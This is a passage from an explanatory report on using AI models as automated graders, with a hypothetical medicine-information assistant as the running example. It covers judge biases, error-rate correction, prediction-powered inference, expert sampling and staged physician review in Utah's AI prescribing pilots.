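| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the examiners failed. Its marks also barely reflected how much worse one text was than the others. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The examiners gave all three texts 0, and GPT-4o gave all three 28. Claude's text, for example, cited articles that don't exist. The marks were much closer on style and language, which was worth only 10 points.

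The examiners found the texts convincing at first and saw the faults only when they read more closely. GPT-4o's grades seem to reflect only how the texts first appear, much like the judgments of unsure users.

The study used only one exam question with three answers, and its judge, GPT-4o, was already a year and a half old when the study appeared in November 2025. A current judge would probably have been harsher, since GPT-4o trails far behind newer models on JudgeBench, though nobody has repeated the test. The criteria also made it easy to be lenient. Scoring "uses existing, necessary and applicable laws" from 0 to 30 requires far more judgment than a yes-or-no criterion such as "every article cited exists", which a program could check against the statute book.

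Newer models can be lenient too. Even with MKA's precise rubric lines, the automated grader was more likely to pass a criterion that experts had failed than to fail one they had passed. Tests like JudgeBench can't reveal this tendency because they make the judge choose between two answers, so it can't approve both. The medicine company needs to know about it because its judge would grade one answer at a time.

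### Order, length and family

When a judge compares two answers, their order can influence its choice. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias of the judges Norman and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of an even split between the first and second answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points, and GPT-5.4, a much newer model, was off by 8.3. A judge's age or maker therefore does not reliably predict this bias.

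These averages can hide errors that cancel out, as when a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is more informative. For the typical judge, it was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o-mini it reached 38%. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. For single answers, Han and colleagues similarly swapped the order of the reference and the answer, then averaged the two scores.

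Evidence is mixed on whether automated graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. But *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) reports strong preferences for longer answers in some models, in tests where one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

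Gemini 2.5 Pro thus looks unbiased in one study and heavily biased in the other, probably because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, while padding an answer isolates the effect of length. Padding tests are more relevant to a company whose assistant might learn to ramble. Judges that grade answers about images have this bias too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more easily than the order of the answers did.

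Judges may also favour their own outputs, or those of related models, which researchers call *self-preference*. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. But in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, judges choosing between answers from Gemini and Claude didn't consistently side with their own family. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that labels can also bias judges, so the company should remove any mention of which model wrote an answer.

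The judge should also come from a different developer than the assistant. This guards against favouritism and makes the judge less likely to share the assistant's gaps in knowledge. Shared gaps may be why some judges miss faults that users had pointed out.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Most judges are fairly consistent when they see the same pair again, but less so when the form of the question changes. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23% of pairs. Sometimes the answer with the lower score won the comparison, and sometimes two answers with equal scores didn't tie.

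The comparisons also contradicted one another in 15% of the small sets of answers the researchers examined. The judge sometimes rated A above B, B above C and C above A, which makes it impossible to say which answer is best. More often, it rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C.

Part of the trouble is that five scores are too few. Two answers can both deserve a 4 even though one is clearly better. Wang and colleagues therefore let the judge score on a finer scale, and instead of taking its single most likely score, they averaged all the scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

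S = Σ s × P(s)

If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the weighted average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would get 4.1. The ordinary method takes the most likely score, so it gives both answers a 4. Using the weighted average cut the conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23% to 15%. A related method for breaking ties cut the contradictions among comparisons from 15% to 4%.

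Llama 3.1 70B is an old model, and newer judges may give fewer contradictory verdicts. The company can avoid most of these problems anyway by asking for yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. If it compares two versions of its assistant, it should use the same method throughout, because switching from scores to comparisons could change which version looks better.

### What a machine's verdict costs

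Developers charge for models by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. Suppose the medicine company sends its judge 3,000 tokens per answer, enough for the instruction, the question, the answer, the rubric and a passage from the leaflet.

| Evaluator | Cost per verdict | One verdict on each of 10,000 answers | Kappa on JudgeBench |
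|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.00045 | $4.50 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0075 | $75 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.015 | $150 | 0.88 |
| Pharmacist | $25 | $250,000 | – |

A pharmacist's verdict costs about 1,700 times as much as one from Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for the models exclude the cost of the text they write, which is small if the judge gives a verdict and a short reason but much larger if it reasons at length first. Even at ten times the price per verdict, Claude Opus 4.6 would grade all 10,000 answers for $1,500. The company therefore has little reason to choose a worse judge to save money, but a higher price doesn't guarantee a better one. GPT-4o, the judge in the Polish exam, cost almost 17 times as much as GPT-oss 120B and did far worse on JudgeBench.

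The main expense is the material that people prepare. If a pharmacist takes 15 minutes to write a reference answer, references for the 200 most common questions cost $5,000, more than the price of two years of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6. The company can reuse the references every month until a leaflet changes. It also has to pay pharmacists to grade a sample of the answers the judge grades, because that is the only way to find out how often the judge is wrong.

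## Checking an automated grader against experts

The medicine company's model judge can grade all 10,000 answers for about $150 a month, while its pharmacists can grade 400 for $20,000. If both grade the same 400 answers, the company can measure how often the judge errs in each direction, then correct the judge's score for those errors.

### Grading the same answers twice

The check has five steps:

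1. Draw the answers at random from everything the assistant wrote that month.
2. Have pharmacists grade them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle the cases where they disagree.
3. Count separately the wrong answers that the grader accepted and the correct answers that it rejected.
4. Compare the grader's agreement with the pharmacists to the expert agreement level.
5. Repeat the check when the assistant, the grader or the grader's instruction changes.

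Answers that users had complained about would be easier to collect, but they would mostly contain errors that users can spot, which may also be easier for the grader to catch. The pharmacists shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, which could sway them and make the grader look better than it is.

The pharmacists' own mistakes can make a good grader look bad. Suppose the company compares a flawless grader with one pharmacist who is right 85% of the time. As in the earlier example, this pharmacist rejects 116 of the 400 answers, 48 of them wrongly. The grader accepts those 48, so its false acceptance rate seems to be 41% when it is really zero. If a third pharmacist settles disagreements between two others, the apparent rate only falls to about 21%. The examples below assume that the settled verdicts are right, but a real company should recheck the answers on which the grader and the pharmacists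 disagree.

Repeating the check is cheap when only the grader changes, because the pharmacists' verdicts remain valid and a new model can grade the same 400 answers for about $6. A new version of the assistant writes different answers, which the pharmacists have to grade. The company also needs new answers if it has rewritten the grader's instruction to fix mistakes found in the sample, since the grader will do well on those cases.

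When Hisada and colleagues had their automated grader judge the same AI answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts differed.

### Too few wrong answers

Suppose the pharmacists find 80 wrong answers among the 400, and the grader accepted 20 of them. Its estimated false acceptance rate is 25%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 80) = 0.095

The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 34%. The false rejection rate is much more certain. If the grader rejected 16 of the 320 correct answers, the estimate is 5%, give or take 2.4 percentage points.

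The margin for the false acceptance rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample, so a better assistant makes its grader harder to check:

| Assistant's true share correct | Answers graded | Wrong answers among them | Margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 20 | ±19 points | $5,000 |
| 80% | 400 | 80 | ±9.5 points | $20,000 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 320 | ±4.7 points | $80,000 |
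| 95% | 400 | 20 | ±19 points | $20,000 |

A perfect result on a small sample proves little. A grader that accepts 14% of wrong answers still has a 5% chance of rejecting all 20 in the sample. (The formula above would give a margin of zero in that case, so it isn't suitable for very small counts.)

The company can combine several months' samples if neither the assistant nor the grader has changed. It can also plant errors in correct answers, though these may be easier for the grader to catch than real ones.

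Another option is to check cases that look suspicious, but this can miss the errors that matter most. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A human reviewer then checked 50 of the judge's verdicts, including 26 from cases where it had failed an answer on some criterion or had given inconsistent verdicts when rerun. The reviewer agreed with all 50, but would have agreed with only 48 if the sample had included different repeats of the two inconsistent verdicts.

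This is good evidence that the judge didn't reject answers unfairly. But the reviewer saw few answers that the judge had passed for correctness, which is where false acceptances would appear. Of the 24 verdicts drawn at random, 14 were about tone and ten were about correctness, far too few to estimate how often the judge accepted a wrong answer.

### Correcting the reported score

The share of answers that a grader accepts has two parts, the correct answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong answers that it lets through:

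observed share = true share × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true share) × false acceptance rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = false acceptance rate + true share × (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

and therefore

true share = (observed share − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

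The medicine company's grader accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, so it marks 81% of answers as correct. The formula gives (0.81 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 80%, the true share. The users also reject 5% of correct answers but accept 70% of wrong ones, so they mark 90% as correct. The formula again gives the true share, (0.90 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 80%.

The grader's corrected score is more reliable than the users'. Dividing by 0.25 to correct the users' score multiplies any error in the observed share by four, while dividing by 0.70 for the grader multiplies it by only 1.4. Mistakes in the estimated error rates also affect the users' score more. If the company underestimates the false acceptance rate by five points, the users' corrected score is five points too high and the grader's is 1.5 points too high.

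The correction also shows that raw scores shrink differences. If the assistant improves from 80% to 95% correct, the grader's score rises from 81% to 91.5%, which is 10.5 points instead of 15. The users' score rises by less than four points, from 90% to about 94%. Lee and colleagues point out that raw scores overrate poor models and underrate good ones. For this grader, the change happens at 83% correct, where its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

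### How precise the corrected score is

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the observed share. Lee and colleagues use this formula for the variance of the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/w + t² × r(1 − r)/c] / (1 − r − a)²

Here p is the observed share among n machine-graded answers, and t is the corrected share. The false acceptance rate a is estimated from the w wrong answers in the experts' sample, and the false rejection rate r from the c correct ones.

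For the medicine company, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000015, 0.000094 and 0.000095. The first is by far the smallest, so having the program grade more answers would hardly help. The corrected score is 80%, give or take 4 percentage points. If the company estimated the users' error rates from the same 400 answers, the margin for the users' corrected score would be about 11 points.

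The pharmacists' verdicts on the 400 answers already give 80%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the company gains nothing by correcting that month's score. The correction is useful in later months, when the company can apply it to the grader's new scores without paying pharmacists again, provided the error rates stay the same. The formula still works if the assistant's share of correct answers changes, because neither error rate depends on that share.

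Changing the mix of correct and wrong answers in the sample makes little difference here. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then deciding how many more of each to grade. By their formula, the best sample of 400 for this grader would contain about 133 wrong answers instead of 80, which would reduce the margin only from 4.0 to 3.8 points.

A different method makes better use of both sets of verdicts in the same month. It is called PPI++ (PPI stands for prediction-powered inference), and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it in this form:

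estimate = experts' share in the sample + λ × (grader's share overall − grader's share in the sample)

Suppose the 400 answers happen to be slightly worse than usual. The pharmacists find 78% correct, and the grader accepts 79.6% of the sample but 81% of all answers. With λ at 0.7, roughly the best value here, the estimate rises from 78% to 79%. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, the smallest of the three. But the company needs new expert verdicts for every version of the assistant, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction might let it reuse old ones.

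### When the correction makes things worse

Reusing error rates is safe only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers. Suppose the company tests a new version of its assistant that writes more persuasively. Only 78% of the new version's answers are correct, but the grader accepts 50% of the wrong ones instead of 25%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 80% | 78% |
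| Grader's raw score | 81% | 85.1% |
| Score corrected with the old error rates | 80% | 85.9% |

The new version is 2 points worse, but it comes out 4 points ahead in the raw scores and 6 points ahead in the corrected scores. The correction increases the error because it divides the mistaken 4-point lead by 0.70.

Fiedler found this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The table shows *Youden's J*, the number that the correction divides by. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

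| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's biology answers than Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores, one comparison gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Uncorrected scores can also mislead. In maths, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart, with the wrong model ahead.

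In simulations, PPI++ performed better because it uses separate expert verdicts for each model, but it can't correct for a very poor judge. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model with its margin of error, and the difference in J between models. If J is low, readers should treat every estimate with caution, including the corrected ones. A small sample could easily miss a difference in J, so finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the error rates are equal.

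Error rates can also vary with what the grader is checking. In *MeditronFO*, a project that trains medical models on public data, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade answers on HealthBench. For one model, they could compare Gemma's scores with scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only general criteria, so no single constant could convert one grader's scores into the other's.

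The medicine company would have this problem if its questions changed. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers about doses and 40% of wrong answers about drug interactions. With equal numbers of each, it accepts 25% of wrong answers overall. If three quarters of next month's wrong answers are about interactions, that rate rises to 32.5%. The corrected score would then rise from 80% to 82% even though the assistant hadn't improved. Using a separate error rate for each topic would fix this, but the company would need enough wrong answers on each topic to measure its rate.

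### When 68% agreement is good

An automated grader's rate of agreement with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. Two studies of model judges both reported 68% agreement but drew opposite conclusions.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in their own field (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*). GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%. Random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers concluded that experts should stay involved. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

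In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared two AI-written reports on AI research. GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The paper therefore concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more closely than a typical expert does.

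That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because there were only ten pairs of reports, with five experts for each. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own rate of 58%. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

An automated grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without having more expertise than they do. It only has to side with the majority and so avoid the quirks of individual experts. If five experts split four to one, two experts picked at random agree 60% of the time, but a grader that sides with the majority agrees with a randomly picked expert 80% of the time.

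### Model judges against physicians

The largest comparison in medicine uses the HealthBench cases on which physicians had often disagreed. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, decide whether AI answers met the criteria in all 29,511 cases. They scored the model against each physician's verdict, and each physician against the others who had graded the same case. Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.698 and the physicians' was 0.672. With so many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

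In Japan, Hisada and colleagues tested nine automated graders against 997 verdicts that physicians had settled after grading the answers separately. The graders' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, all above the 0.756 between two physicians. Qwen3.8-27B with its written reasoning switched off scored highest, and the larger commercial model GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest.

The Japanese comparison favours the graders because it measures them against settled verdicts but measures the physicians against each other. Two physicians who are each right 86% of the time, and who make independent mistakes, would agree on about 76% of verdicts, which is almost exactly how often these physicians agreed. The best grader, at 0.851, may therefore be about as accurate as one physician, and the weakest of the nine may be less accurate. The physicians were also revising the criteria while they graded, so a separate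 panel using the finished criteria might have reached different verdicts.

### The alternative annotator test

The *alternative annotator test* is a way to check whether a grader could replace an expert. It leaves out one expert at a time and measures whether that expert or the grader agrees more with the remaining experts.

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used the test for a benchmark based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Three legal experts independently scored the same 50 AI answers from 0 to 10. On average, two experts' scores differed by almost two points, and their weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.49. The automated grader used the lowest score from three models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, to prevent a model from scoring its own answers too highly.

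For each answer, the researchers averaged two experts' scores and gave a win to whichever score was closer to that average, the automated grader's or the third expert's.

| Expert left out | Answers won by the grader | Answers won by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 |

A statistical test then checks whether each result could easily be due to chance. The grader passes if its *winning rate*, the share of experts it matches or beats by this standard, is at least 0.5. Here it was 1.00. Researchers can also add a margin in the grader's favor, called ε, to reflect its lower cost, but Fan and colleagues set it to zero.

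This is a strong result for 50 answers, and the paper calls the grader a statistically justified replacement for experts. But the test may favour a grader that avoids extreme scores, because the average of two experts is usually less extreme than a single expert's score. Fan and colleagues examined four individual model judges and found the largest gaps between model and human scores on answers where the experts disagreed, so a grader can win most of the 50 comparisons and still be unreliable on borderline cases.

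Another legal study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), had a legal expert and three models from 2024 judge the same 30 sets of passages, each taken from a European Court of Human Rights case. They judged whether the passages were enough to conclude that someone's rights had been violated. The sample was too small to show how well the models agreed with the expert. The highest kappa between a model and the expert was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which covers everything from almost no agreement beyond chance to good agreement.

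Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models aren't yet reliable enough for this kind of work. Their data don't support using the models, but don't rule out that one could be useful. Only one expert gave verdicts, so the models also couldn't be compared with how often experts agree with each other. The expert work cost thousands of euros, which helps explain why such studies are often small.

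### Is matching the experts enough?

Many researchers accept a grader once it agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with each other. There is a good case for this, because experts' own disagreements limit how closely any grader can be expected to match them. A company that would act on a second pharmacist's verdict also has little reason to reject an equally accurate program, especially if the program can grade every answer.

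But agreement can hide which kind of mistake a grader makes, as it did with the users and the stricter evaluator in the first example. The table compares the medicine company's grader with the pharmacist who is right 85% of the time:

| | Pharmacist | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 85% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa with the truth | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with a second such pharmacist | 74.5% | 79% |
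| Wrong answers accepted, out of 2,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 8,000 | 1,200 | 400 |

The grader agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, but it accepts 200 more wrong answers a month than the pharmacist does. If the company cares most about preventing dangerous advice, it should prefer the pharmacist.

Agreement among experts can also be too low to be a useful benchmark for a grader. In another part of their work, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a model judge compare pairs of medical answers on several qualities. On safety, its kappa with clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.306. The judge agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another, but they agreed so little on which answer was safer that this is weak evidence that the judge can recognise the safer answer.

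Average agreement also doesn't show how a grader handles rare, serious errors. Two model judges that screened the project's training data, one of them Gemma 4 31B, found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These numbers are tiny, but Gemma had outscored physicians on HealthBench, where it was given a criterion specifying what to look for. Hisada and colleagues caution that their validation measures how faithfully a grader applies the rubric, not whether it catches unexpected errors or whether an answer is safe in practice.

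Mistakes also have different consequences when one grader judges every answer. A pharmacist who doesn't know about a drug interaction misjudges only the answers they grade, and a colleague may notice, whereas a program with the same gap misgrades all such answers every month. If the company uses the program's scores to choose between versions of its assistant, it may even choose a version because the program misses that version's errors.

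Matching the experts is therefore a sensible minimum, but the company should also decide before the check what false acceptance rate it can tolerate. For the most dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose, it can run a separate test with planted examples. If it plants 59 such errors and the grader catches them all, the grader's true miss rate for that kind of error is unlikely to be above 5%. If the grader misses several, high agreement with the experts on ordinary answers doesn't make up for it.

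## Dividing the work and settling disagreements

The medicine company now has a model judge whose error rates it knows, pharmacists it can afford for a few hundred answers a month, and users who click "correct" or "not correct". It needs their verdicts on one sample of the assistant's answers to estimate how many are correct, and on a different sample to find the ones that aren't.

### Correcting the grader's average with a sample

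To estimate the share of correct answers, the company can take the grader's average over all outputs and add the average difference between the pharmacists' verdicts and the grader's on a random sample. Count "correct" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The grader accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, so its average over all 10,000 answers is 0.81. The pharmacists grade 400 of them:

| Pharmacists | Grader | Answers | Difference |
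|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 304 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 16 | +1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 |

The differences add up to −4, or −0.01 per answer, so the estimate is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name and extended it to medians and regressions. For a simple average, as they point out, it is the same as the *difference estimator* from survey statistics. Its standard error, which is about half the 95% margin of error, is

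√(variance of the differences / n + variance of the grader's verdicts / N)

Here n is the number of answers graded by the pharmacists and N the number graded by the grader. The pharmacists and the grader differ on 36 of the 400 answers, or 9%, so the variance of the differences is about 0.09. The variance of the pharmacists' verdicts is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The combined estimate is more precise because the differences, which the company has to estimate from only 400 answers, vary less than the verdicts.

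With the pharmacists alone, the standard error is √(0.16/400) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. With the grader's help, it is √(0.09/400 + 0.154/10,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.55 points. (The true figure is slightly smaller, because the formula treats the 400 and the 10,000 as separate sets and here they overlap.) Pharmacists working alone would have to grade 666 answers to be as precise. At $50 per answer, the extra 266 would cost $13,300, while the grader costs about $150.

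The method doesn't require a good grader, but it requires a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the grader's verdicts also mustn't depend on that sample, so the company can't reuse answers it has already used to improve the grader's instruction.

### Why users' clicks add so little

Suppose every user clicks, as in the first example, and the company uses their verdicts instead of the grader's. Users disagree with the pharmacists on 18% of answers. This is partly because users consistently accept too many answers, a bias that the correction removes. But the variance of the differences is still 0.17, more than the 0.16 for the pharmacists' verdicts alone. The standard error rises to about 2.1 points, so the company would do better to ignore the clicks.

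The plain method overcorrects because it treats every accepted answer as correct and every rejected answer as wrong. Suppose users happened to accept 91% of the answers in the sample and 90% overall. The method assumes the sample is one point better than the rest and lowers the estimate by one point. But accepted answers are correct 84% of the time and rejected answers 40% of the time, so an extra point of accepted answers comes with only about 0.44 extra points of correct ones.

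*PPI++* (2023), the version in the previous section, avoids this by adjusting the weight λ, which the plain method fixes at 1. The best weight for the users is about 0.44, for the reason just given. The best weight for the grader is about 0.73, because the answers it accepts are correct 94% of the time and the answers it rejects are correct 21% of the time.

| Evaluator added to 400 expert verdicts | Standard error, plain method | Standard error, best weight | Expert verdicts needed for the same precision, best weight |
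|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 points | 2.00 points | 400 |
| Users | 2.08 points | 1.89 points | about 450 |
| Grader | 1.55 points | 1.43 points | about 780 |

With the best weight, the users' clicks reduce the variance by about 11%, so ten thousand clicks add about as much precision as 50 expert verdicts. With the plain method, poor predictions can reduce precision. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes them as merely failing to improve it, but that is true only if the weight is adjustable.

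The correlation between the users' verdicts and the pharmacists' is one third, and the 11% is its square. For the grader, the squared correlation is 51%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the same quantity to choose between automated graders when comparing two AI systems. The squared correlation is approximately the share of human verdicts that a grader saves, provided the grader has graded far more outputs than the humans have. A grader that tends to prefer the worse answer can also save human work, because its negative correlation becomes positive when squared and the weight on its verdicts becomes negative.

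In Gao and colleagues' tests on machine translation, comparisons were generally more precise when humans judged both systems on the same inputs. To compare two versions of its assistant, the medicine company should therefore have the pharmacists grade both versions' answers to the same questions.

With optional clicks, users would contribute even less. At the click rates in the earlier example, only about five of the 400 sampled answers would have a rating, which is too few to improve an estimate much. Morandi and Viswanathan's worry about who chooses to click matters less here, because the company can treat "no click" as a third kind of verdict, and the random sample will include unclicked answers at their usual rate.

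### Which answers to send to an expert

The company needs rules for deciding which answers to send to a pharmacist, because a precise estimate that 80% are correct doesn't show which ones are wrong.

When the stakes are high, an answer should go to an expert even if every cheap evaluator accepts it. The rule should depend on the question or the patient rather than on a model's judgment of the risk, because a model that misjudges an answer may also misjudge how dangerous it is. A Utah pilot with the company Legion uses an AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or a pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. The medicine company could use a similar list that includes young children, pregnancy and blood thinners.

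Disagreement between evaluators is another good reason. The next table combines the users' clicks with the grader's verdicts. It assumes that the users' mistakes are independent of the grader's, and that one pharmacist checks each answer without error at $25 per verdict.

| Verdicts | Answers | Wrong answers | Cost of finding one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 470 | 450 (96%) | $26 |
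| User accepts, grader rejects | 1,430 | 1,050 (73%) | $34 |
| User rejects, grader accepts | 530 | 150 (28%) | $88 |
| Both accept | 7,570 | 350 (5%) | $541 |

When both reject an answer, it is almost certainly wrong, so a pharmacist's review adds little. The review is more useful when they disagree. If the company uses two model judges, it can also send the pharmacist answers on which the judges split or one returns "Unknown".

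Users click only after they have read the answer, so a disagreement involving their clicks comes too late to stop a patient from acting on that answer. The grader can check each answer before the patient sees it. If the assistant withheld every answer that the grader rejected and referred the patient to a pharmacist instead, it would stop 1,500 wrong answers a month but also withhold 400 correct ones.

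Unfamiliar topics also need an expert, because the grader's known error rates may not apply to them. For instance, a newly approved medicine may be missing from both the grader's training and the answers the company used to check the grader. Morandi and Viswanathan propose a program that groups questions by meaning and treats those that fit no group as a possible new topic, but they haven't tested how well it works. A simpler rule is to send a pharmacist the first 20 answers about any medicine that has no expert-graded answers yet.

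These rules miss a wrong answer to an ordinary question if the user and the grader both accept it. The table gives 350 as the number of wrong answers that both accept, including those on high-stakes questions and new topics, but the number could be as high as 500 if persuasive errors fool both evaluators. The company therefore also has to send pharmacists a random sample of all answers. This is an expensive way to find errors, but no other method can reveal a type of error nobody suspected.

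The random share can also supply the estimate of overall quality. With the grader's help and the best weight, 200 random answers give a standard error of 2.0 points, the same as 400 without the grader. This saves $10,000 of the company's $20,000 budget, which it can spend on the answers most likely to be wrong or dangerous:

| Answers sent to pharmacists | Number | Pharmacists per answer | Cost | Wrong answers among them |
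|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random share | 200 | 2 | $10,000 | 40 |
| High-stakes questions | 250 | 1 | $6,250 | 50 |
| User accepts, grader rejects | 150 | 1 | $3,750 | 110 |
| Total | 600 | | $20,000 | 200 |

Using the whole budget to check 400 random answers would have found 80 wrong ones. These totals don't include the effects of overlaps and third opinions, and they are based on the assumption that the assistant is right as often on high-stakes questions as on others.

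The company must keep the random share separate when it estimates quality. Averaging all 600 verdicts would suggest that 67% of the assistant's answers are correct, which is too low because the company deliberately included answers that were likely to be wrong.

### Loosening review in stages

A new assistant has no record to show which of its answers are safe to leave unchecked. One solution is to have experts review everything at first and then gradually less. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the pilot has three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

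| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, so physicians have a fairly narrow decision to check.

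To reach the next stage, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious side effects among its patients, and the state's written approval. The first two requirements are weak evidence after only 100 patients. An AI with 92% agreement in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100. Legion's agreement requirements are stricter, at more than 98% on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

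The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because the physicians review a prescription the AI has already written. In the experiment with teaching videos, experts objected to fewer than half of the errors that researchers had planted in a machine's scores. If a tenth of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, and a physician noticed fewer than half of those and approved the rest, agreement would still be above 94%. Having two physicians in the first stage helps, but it would help more if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

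Who the physicians work for matters too. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing the pilot. The state's contract with the company, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for monitoring but allows it to share anonymised data with state-vetted auditors. An outside audit would be more useful than a higher agreement rate from the company's own team.

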